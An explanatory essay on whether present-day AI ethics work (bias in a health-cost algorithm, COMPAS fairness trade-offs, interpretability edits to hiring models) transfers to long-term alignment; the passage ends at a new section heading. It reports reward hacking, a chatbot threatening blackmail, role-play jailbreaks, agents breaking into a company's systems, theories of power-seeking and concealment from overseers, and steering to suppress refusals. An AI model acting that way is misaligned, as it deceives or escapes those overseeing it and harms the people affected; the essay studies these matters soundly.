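# Linking present-day AI ethics and long-term AI alignment: whether the work transfers and which rules serve both

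## What are the two agendas, and what would it mean to link them?

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and policy concerned with the harm AI can do. People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency and the other effects of AI systems on people. People in AI safety try to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially in highly capable systems. Both groups want AI to turn out well for society, and an outsider might easily take them for one field. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, did so until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) thinks the remark is exaggerated, though closer to the truth than one might wish.

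The practical question behind the dispute is whether work on present-day AI ethics helps with long-term alignment, and vice versa. For example, a company that learns to find racial bias in a hiring model may or may not have learned something about finding hidden goals in a much stronger model. Answering the question requires some care with terms, because several important ones have more than one meaning.

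### The problems on each side

An AI system is biased when it treats some groups of people worse than others for no good reason. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now head of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview that this happened partly because the training pictures mostly showed white people (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*).

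The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines transparency as the degree to which people can know what shaped a system's output, such as its training data, the features of the input that mattered, or what the system would have decided in other circumstances. A bank's credit model is opaque, for example, if a rejected customer cannot find out whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

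Accountability means that some person or organisation has to answer for what a system does. Seth Baum, a risk researcher who interviewed Amodei in 2016, used the photo labels as an example of missing accountability. Neither the company nor its programmers meant to insult anyone, so it is unclear whom a court should hold liable. Assigning responsibility is harder with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues point out that when several agents interact, it may be hard to establish when and how a failure occurred. Bias, opacity and missing accountability are narrow problems, meaning specific faults of a current system or of its use.

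Bengio and colleagues define alignment, the central term on the safety side, as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They leave open whether these belong to the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. A system need not be powerful to be misaligned. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot produced messages threatening a user with blackmail and hacking, which nobody had intended. Long-term alignment work is research and policy aimed at keeping future systems, which would be much more capable than today's, aligned and under human control.

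Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the word "alignment" suggests two well-defined things that an engineer could bring into line. In practice it is unclear whether a system should follow people's stated preferences, the preferences their behaviour reveals, their interests or their values, and people also disagree with one another. They also consider "misalignment" a euphemism when someone loses a job because of a biased model. Under a definition as broad as the one above, a biased hiring model is almost automatically misaligned with somebody's norms, so calling it misaligned is little evidence of a deeper similarity to the problems that long-term alignment research studies.

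Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that much of this literature never defines control itself.

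Some of the disagreement is over whether control is all or nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so it technically includes both a chatbot getting round a guardrail and people slowly dropping out of the systems that govern collective life. Bengio and colleagues call the slow kind "passive" loss of control, as distinct from the "active" kind, in which a system undermines its overseers. Passive loss doesn't require an AI to rebel, and many people in AI ethics would recognise it as one of their own concerns.

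### How two communities formed

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced the dispute to the first decades of AI. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI soon, and in 1965 Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When human-level AI did not arrive as expected, most researchers turned to narrow systems for a single domain, and many came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability. Baum called the two factions "presentists", who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI.

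Most of Baum's presentists were engineers who judged research by its intellectual merit and thought its social effects were someone else's job, so "presentist" is not an early word for AI ethicist. Other presentists cared a great deal about those effects. One of them, Kate Crawford of Microsoft, in 2016 called worry about machines smarter than humans a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were already building into software. By then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had led people to take the futurists seriously, and deep learning had made both positions look more urgent. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the two fields in their present form to these years. AI safety drew on the writing of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about risks to human existence, while AI ethics formed around two conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES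 (AI, ethics and society).

The two sides' moral starting points were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Many futurists reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them. Baum noted the irony that the principle of equality that condemns racial bias also leads some futurists to set racial bias aside, because they think its long-run consequences are small. Bristow and colleagues argue that the main factual disagreement is over how likely anyone is to build agents that humans cannot control at all.

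In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four others tried a way round the dispute. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong, and they illustrated each problem with an imaginary cleaning robot:

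- The designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path (a negative side effect). A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost phones, without asking the owner about every object (scalable oversight).
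- The objective is right and the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or it takes habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (a failure of robustness to distributional shift).

They deliberately left out superintelligence because they thought such scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They also listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and expected "fruitful intersection" with their own.

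By Amodei's account in the Conn interview, both factions liked the result. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and a vocal sceptic about long-term risk, told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. People who worried about superintelligence also approved, and Amodei thought this was because reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than humans would lead to the scenarios that Bostrom describes. His explanation amounts to a claim that lessons from weak systems will hold for strong ones. Nobody could test that claim in 2016, and Amodei himself offered it as a hope.

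Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, went further and called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. They argued that researchers focused on the long term should care about present issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect what happens later. Researchers who work on privacy or algorithmic bias, in turn, could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The first reason concerns early choices that are hard to undo and the second concerns borrowing a skill, and neither depends on bias and loss of control being the same kind of problem.

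The call did not end the dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It drew over 30,000 signatures, but other researchers on AI's social risks objected that it overlooked harms the industry was already causing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still found a divide that affects which risks governments and firms put first.

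### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Much of this argument has used the vocabulary of time, and the vocabulary is part of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use the two labels for four different things, often switching from one to another within a single definition:

- *Capabilities*: does the issue come from current systems or from much more advanced ones?
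- *Impacts*: do the consequences fall on society at once or far into the future?
- *Certainty*: is the issue well understood or speculative?
- *Extremity*: does the researcher look at harms of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time, while the last two have more to do with a researcher's motives. Certainty and extremity also conflict, because researchers who want to study the largest harms usually have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this conflict may be a central cause of the split. They also note that much of the disagreement over whether to worry about advanced AI seems to depend on whether large advances in capabilities are possible any time soon.

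Three issues show how the dimensions come apart.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo service mislabels Black people | Current | Immediate | Documented | Limited in scale |
| Automated decisions entrench inequality | Current | Decades, perhaps irreversible | Uncertain | Possibly society-wide |
| A superhuman system escapes human control | Far beyond current | Lasting, perhaps permanent | Speculative and disputed | Up to human extinction |

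The middle row does not fit a two-way scheme. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are permanently changing norms of privacy. A Cambridge essay, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, suggests that algorithmic bias, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today. This is possible, though nobody has shown it to be likely, but it falls outside the interests of anyone who studies only immediate harms or only advanced systems.

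The labels also lead to arguments in which people address different questions. In 2016 Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not assume it would come soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem now.

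The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become less accurate since 2020. Bristow and colleagues observe that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, which makes "near-term" an odd name for them. Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" altogether, because estimates of the time left until AI transforms society had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, single-digit years. Those forecasts are open to dispute, but there is also evidence against the label that doesn't depend on them. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. This was a problem from the "long-term" list, but it involved current capabilities, had an immediate impact and was amply documented.

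OpenAI could still move to contain its agents, so the episode was not extreme enough to meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, though it comes much closer to the one in the European code. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level needed for a severe loss of control. Mild cases have now been documented, while severe ones remain hypothetical. The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are also imperfect, since a duty to future people is an ethical view and a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it affects, but they do refer to existing communities.

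### Three kinds of link

People who call for linking the two fields may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

Linking the two agendas may mean transfer, where a finding or method from one field works in the other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs transparency with interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, and accountability with scalable oversight. These pairs are plausible because opacity and weak supervision are problems in both fields. Shared problems are a reason to look for transfer, but they don't show that a method will transfer. Somebody would have to test a technique that exposes racial bias on a model with a concealed goal to find out whether it exposes that too.

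They may mean shared institutions: the same researchers, conferences, funders or public bodies. The evidence for this is who works together and what each body covers, but a team can include people from both fields without its work covering both subjects. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues is an example. Two of its writers work in both fields: Carina Prunkl, a lead writer who argued in 2020 against a simple two-way division, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a member of the writing group. The 2025 edition dealt with bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition dropped both topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its introduction points to a United Nations panel for the broader concerns.

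Or they may mean that one rule reduces both kinds of risk. Baum thought this feasible if legislators phrased rules generally enough to outlast changes in the technology. A duty to report serious incidents, for instance, could in principle cover both a benefits system that discriminates and an agent that leaves its test environment. Whether it does depends on whom the law binds, which harms trigger the duty and whether anyone enforces it.

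The two agendas can be linked in one way without being linked in the others. The reporting duty would work even if bias and deception shared no mechanism. A safety researcher can use a method from a fairness paper without meeting the people who wrote it and without any new legislation. Two teams can share a building and a budget and have nothing to teach each other. So the popularity of a joint law is not evidence that the underlying problems are alike, and a failed experiment on transfer barely changes the case for such a law.

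## Is an unfair system a small case of a misaligned one?

People who think bias and misalignment are the same kind of failure usually point to proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use to train or judge a system in place of what they really want. For example, a hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but no database records need directly. The developer therefore trains the system to predict something the database does record. Where that quantity doesn't match patients' needs, the system still predicts the quantity rather than the need.

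AI safety researchers describe their own problem in similar terms. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the game's score, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The agent found that it could earn more points by going in circles, crashing into a wall and another boat, than by racing properly. This is reward hacking, like the cleaning robot that disables its own vision.

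If unfairness and misalignment have the same cause, experience with biased software might be practice for aligning much stronger systems. A real case of bias makes it easier to judge how far the comparison holds.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (October 2019), examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

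Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually have no inside access, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, training objective and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

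Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

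The algorithm's bias came from what it was built to predict, each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Race was not an input. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost no bias. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, including poor transport, lack of time because of work or childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately would inevitably underestimate Black patients' relative health needs.

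The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their label, the outcome a model learns to predict. For each model, the table shows what share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
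|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters little if the programme exists to help the sick rather than to save money. Human judgement did not make up for the wrong label. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

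The team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This trial used the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't establish how later versions performed in hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues described an unpaid collaboration with the company to bring such improvements into the product.

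New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth Group, which owned the product, Impact Pro, to show that it did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

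If alignment means doing what the designer intended, an algorithm built to predict cost is aligned if it predicts cost. Obermeyer and colleagues instead judged the algorithm against the purpose of the programme, which was to find people with complex health needs. By that standard, cost was clearly a bad proxy. So the comparison with misalignment works here only after someone has decided whose intentions count.

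### When people disagree about the target

In the health case, most people who understand the problem can agree on the target, which is to help sicker patients first. In other cases, people disagree about the target even when they have all the facts. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of Black and White defendants who received it did reoffend.

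Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no coincidence. Her argument uses four quantities, which one can calculate for each group separately:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among the people rated high risk. Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires the same PPV in both groups.
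- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share rated high risk among people who do not reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share rated low risk among people who do reoffend. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires the same FPR and the same FNR in both groups.

The four quantities are connected by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting people, so it holds for any method of sorting them into high and low risk, including a judge's intuition. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend.

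| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone rated high risk (70% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly rated high risk | 150 | 60 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

The identity gives the same answers. For group A the three factors are 1, 0.43 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.30. For group B the first factor drops to 0.25, which gives 0.075. The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as such a person in group B. If a high rating means a year in prison and a low rating means none, people who would not reoffend serve an average of 3.6 months in group A and 0.9 months in group B.

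A designer can choose which standard to give up. If the designer keeps the PPV at 70% in both groups and lowers group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, the tool has to miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in group A. If the designer instead sets both error rates at 30% in both groups, only 37% of the people rated high risk in group B reoffend, against 70% in group A, so a judge would have to know a defendant's group to know what "high risk" meant. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal PPVs may be the best choice in at least some cases. She also insists that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

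Better engineering can reduce false positives, but it doesn't remove the disparity between the groups. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates fall to 10% and 2.5%. The ratio is still four to one, because when PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the ratio depends only on the base rates. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or every high-risk rating is correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, and no tool predicts reoffending without error.

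The base rates are uncertain. Court records show only whom the police caught, so recorded reoffending is a proxy for reoffending, just as cost was a proxy for need. According to federal figures that Chouldechova cites, the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the recorded base rates are wrong, and so is any fairness audit that relies on them.

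This matters for any plan to specify human values to an AI system. Even a value as simple and widely shared as "treat both groups equally" has at least two reasonable mathematical versions that conflict under ordinary conditions. A more capable system could calculate the trade-off exactly, but the calculation would not determine which version it should follow. A designer could write a weighted compromise into the objective, but people would then dispute the weights. No single compromise would suit every use, either. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns against applying standard fairness metrics carelessly in medicine, because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ between settings.

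The result concerns only one family of fairness standards, so it doesn't prove that human values in general are impossible to specify. Many goals that matter for safety involve no such conflict. For example, almost nobody wants an AI system to resist being switched off. But where standards do conflict, people need a legitimate way to choose a model's objective as well as a technique for making the model follow it.

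### What present failures are evidence for

Some philosophers and safety researchers go beyond the shared structure and argue that current misalignment is evidence about future systems. Their case depends on separating misalignment from incompetence. A chess program that loses is probably aiming to win and playing badly, so it isn't misaligned. Calling a failure misalignment requires some sign that the system could do what its designers wanted. The boat-racing agent could surely have finished the race, which was easier than finding its loop. In early 2023 ChatGPT could plainly write without insulting anyone, yet users could get it to make racist remarks by asking it to play a role. The health algorithm also counts as misaligned on this test, given the programme's purpose, because the same method trained on a different label picked out sicker patients.

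In such cases, designers did not foresee the exact faults and found them hard to repair, even when they had strong commercial reasons to do so. The faults also appeared under several training methods, which suggests that some misalignment is the normal result of machine learning. More capable systems could make the problem worse, because people may be unable to check the work of a system that knows more than they do, and a better optimiser will find more of the gaps between its reward and the intended goal.

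There are also reasons to expect improvement. A more capable model may generalise better from the feedback people give it, and a misaligned product is usually less useful, so companies have a reason to fix it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted in 2023 that customers and regulators would put "huge pressures" on companies to get rid of unaligned systems. The health algorithm shows the risk of relying on customers for this, because its customers were hospitals and the people it harmed were patients. Safety researchers disagree about the size of the danger. In an informal 2021 survey cited in Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others above 95%.

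Even if the general argument is right, a biased classifier supports only part of it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the case for an existential risk, such as human extinction, into steps: some AI systems become capable enough to pose such a risk, some of these develop goals that conflict with human goals, and some of those then seek power to achieve their goals. A bad proxy is evidence that developers can end up with a system whose objective differs from what people want, but not that the system will be powerful or seek power.

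Häggström bases the expectation of power-seeking on a separate theory, developed by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system the same intermediate goals. The system can achieve more if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes its aims. While it is weaker than the people overseeing it, it also has a reason to hide any aims they would object to. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the theory as one would a theorem, but he thinks it has stood up well to more than a decade of criticism.

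The health algorithm turned insurance claims into a score and had nothing corresponding to these intermediate goals. It had no representation of the people who might inspect it, no ability to acquire anything, and no plan to conceal. The researchers met no resistance when they changed the label and produced a new model. They could measure the error after the fact by comparing scores with health records, then test a correction the same way. This method would be much less reassuring for a system that recognised tests and behaved well during them, and it could not prevent an irreversible failure, because it measures errors only after they happen.

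Bias can be hard to see. The researchers needed unusual access to find the fault in the health algorithm, and the obvious check, on costs, would not have revealed it. With COMPAS, nobody can observe the true rate of reoffending. Still, these are ordinary measurement problems, in which nothing is working against the person measuring.

The gap also arises differently in the two cases. Medical costs understated Black patients' needs before anyone trained a model on them, and the model reproduced the distortion. The score in the boat-racing game may have been a fair guide to good racing until an agent started searching for ways to raise it. A better label can remove a distortion that is already in the data, but a label that looked harmless can still fail under a strong enough optimiser. The 84% reduction in the health case is therefore weak evidence that relabelling would work against reward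 hacking.

Researchers can now reason from present-day systems other than the classifiers of the 2010s. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past barriers in pursuit of a goal, which is much closer to what safety researchers fear than any risk score. Comparing misalignment with bias may still be useful for particular methods. Experiments are a better way than analogy to find out whether tools that find bias also find hidden goals, and whether correcting one fault improves a model's behaviour elsewhere.

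### Specification error or injustice

Many people in AI ethics would object to the comparison for a different reason. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, describes how safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the institutions around the technology, which build historical inequalities into it and then spread them. The safety field therefore treats alignment as a problem of control, or how to make a system follow a given objective. The ethics field treats it as a problem of justice, where the main question is whose values and interests the objective represents.

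On this view, choosing the wrong label was only the last step in how the health algorithm became biased. Black patients cost less because they had been getting less care. Developers across the industry predicted cost because it was easy to get from insurance claims and because their customers wanted to save money. The patients had no say in any of this. A new label would change who enters the programme but not the unequal access to care. Calling the problem a specification error also makes it sound like a technical slip, when it was a predictable result of who had the power to define "need".

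New York's regulators took a similar view of responsibility. In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not". They also cited a state law that forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Under such a rule, regulators judge a model by its effect on the people it scores, even if it did what its designer intended.

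Engineers reply that demands for justice are often hard to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A developer told to make a system more just or inclusive may not learn what to change in the model or its training. In the health case, identifying the label as the problem gave the developer something definite to change, and changing it removed most of the measured bias without waiting for American medicine to be reformed. Developers can also target injustice directly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* includes a case study on bias in the diagnosis of pain, which discusses an algorithm built specifically to remedy health disparities. Calling a label wrong need not excuse anyone, since one can add that it was wrong because it carried an existing injustice into the model.

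This reply works well for the health algorithm, because the programme had an agreed purpose and the label did not match it. It works badly for COMPAS, because a tool can satisfy predictive parity and fail error rate balance without containing a mistake that an engineer could correct. Calling this a "specification error" obscures the fact that someone has decided, perhaps without noticing, which people will bear the errors.

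Roytburg and Miller conclude that neither safety nor justice is complete without the other. Justice needs control, because a fair rule is no use in a system that doesn't follow it. But safety needs justice only if "safe" is defined to include "just". UnitedHealth had full control of its cost model, which predicted what the company wanted it to predict, yet passed over sicker patients. A far more capable system could be under its owner's control just as fully and do much more harm to everyone else.

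## Do methods for finding bias also find hidden faults in advanced models?

The researchers who examined the health algorithm could compare its scores with patients' medical records. Nobody has comparable records of a language model's goals, so an auditor can only question the model, watch its behaviour, read its written reasoning or examine the computations inside it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields' literatures overlap on topics including transparency. Researchers have often used race or gender to test methods they also hope to use on more dangerous faults.

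Methods for finding bias transfer to finding hidden faults in advanced models, but they are much better at confirming a suspicion than at producing one. An auditor who suspects racial bias can change the applicant's race and check whether the model's decision changes. The same approach is difficult to use when the auditor fears an unknown aim, because the auditor doesn't know what to change.

### Finding a property inside a model

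A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number on the list usually means nothing to a person, but many properties of a text, such as whether it is about a woman, correspond fairly well to a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of the numbers.

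One way to find a direction in a model's activations is to use labelled examples. Researchers run the model on texts about women and similar texts about men, average the activations for each group, and subtract the men's average from the women's. The position of a new text along the resulting direction indicates how strongly the model represents it as about a woman. The method works only if someone has already chosen the property and collected examples of it.

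A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as an activation has numbers. Training penalised inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at once, which favours features that each do one narrow thing. People then work out what a feature does by reading the passages that activate it most. In this study, the rebuilding missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and that part stays unexplained.

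A model may contain a feature without using it for the task at hand. To check, researchers set the feature to zero and measure how much the output changes. If *m* is a measure of the output on a text *x*, such as the log-probability of the right answer, the effect of feature *a* is:

effect of *a* = *m*(*x*, with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*)

Repeating this for thousands of features is slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the output responds to a small change in each feature.

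### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks and colleagues tried the method on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so a classifier that recognises women scores as well as one that recognises nurses. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

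They found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They inspected each one by hand, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender (50% is chance) | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
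| 55 features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, though it had never seen balanced data itself. The choice of features mattered greatly. The researchers gave up on a version that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, which raised accuracy in the worst-performing group, measured before retraining, from 76.0% to 88.5%.

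Marks and colleagues also had alignment in mind. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. In the training data, approval and good behaviour may coincide as completely as gender and profession did in the biographies, so the model could learn to pursue either. A balanced test set would be hard to build because it would need cases where people approve of bad behaviour and know that it is bad. A method that works without balanced data is therefore useful for alignment as well as fairness.

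The biographies are an easy version of this problem, though. Pythia-70M has only 70 million parameters, and anyone can recognise a feature that promotes female-associated words. A feature for "what a rater will approve of" might be much harder to distinguish from a feature for good work.

### Prompts and internal edits in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested larger models on a more realistic task. They asked each model whether to interview a job applicant and varied the name on the résumé to suggest a different race or gender. They started with 120 real résumés from information technology and dropped nine that were very long. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

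The instructions worked in a simple setting, where the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download). Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points with the same instructions. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

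When a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused this, but deleting it made little difference. The direction may surprise readers who expect models to repeat historical discrimination. It matters less for the question of method, because the models failed to follow instructions to ignore race and gender.

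The alternative was to edit the models' activations:

1. Run the model on synthetic texts about White and Black applicants, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, *u*.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
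4. While the model reads a real résumé, move each activation *v* to that midpoint and leave everything else about it unchanged: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 6 and 2 along *u*, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves activations at 5.5 and 1.8 to 4, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the applicants apart. Karvonen and Marks treated gender the same way.

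In the realistic settings, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on résumés where the only hint of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard or Morehouse rather than Georgetown or Emory, although the texts used to find the direction had signalled race explicitly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by only 0.1 points but Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. Moving activations to the midpoint mattered because setting the direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

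Researchers have already applied this technique across different topics. Early work on "concept erasure" aimed to remove protected attributes from models' representations. Researchers later used a similar operation to stop chatbots from refusing requests. Karvonen and Marks took their version from the work on refusal and applied it to race and gender.

Editing is clearly better than prompting in these experiments, but it can fail in new settings. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Developers therefore have to test an edit in the setting where they plan to use it. This is straightforward for race, because they can swap the names and count the interviews offered. For a concealed aim, they would need another way to tell whether the edit had worked, and a change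 in the model's description of itself would not be enough.

### When the stated reasons leave out the bias

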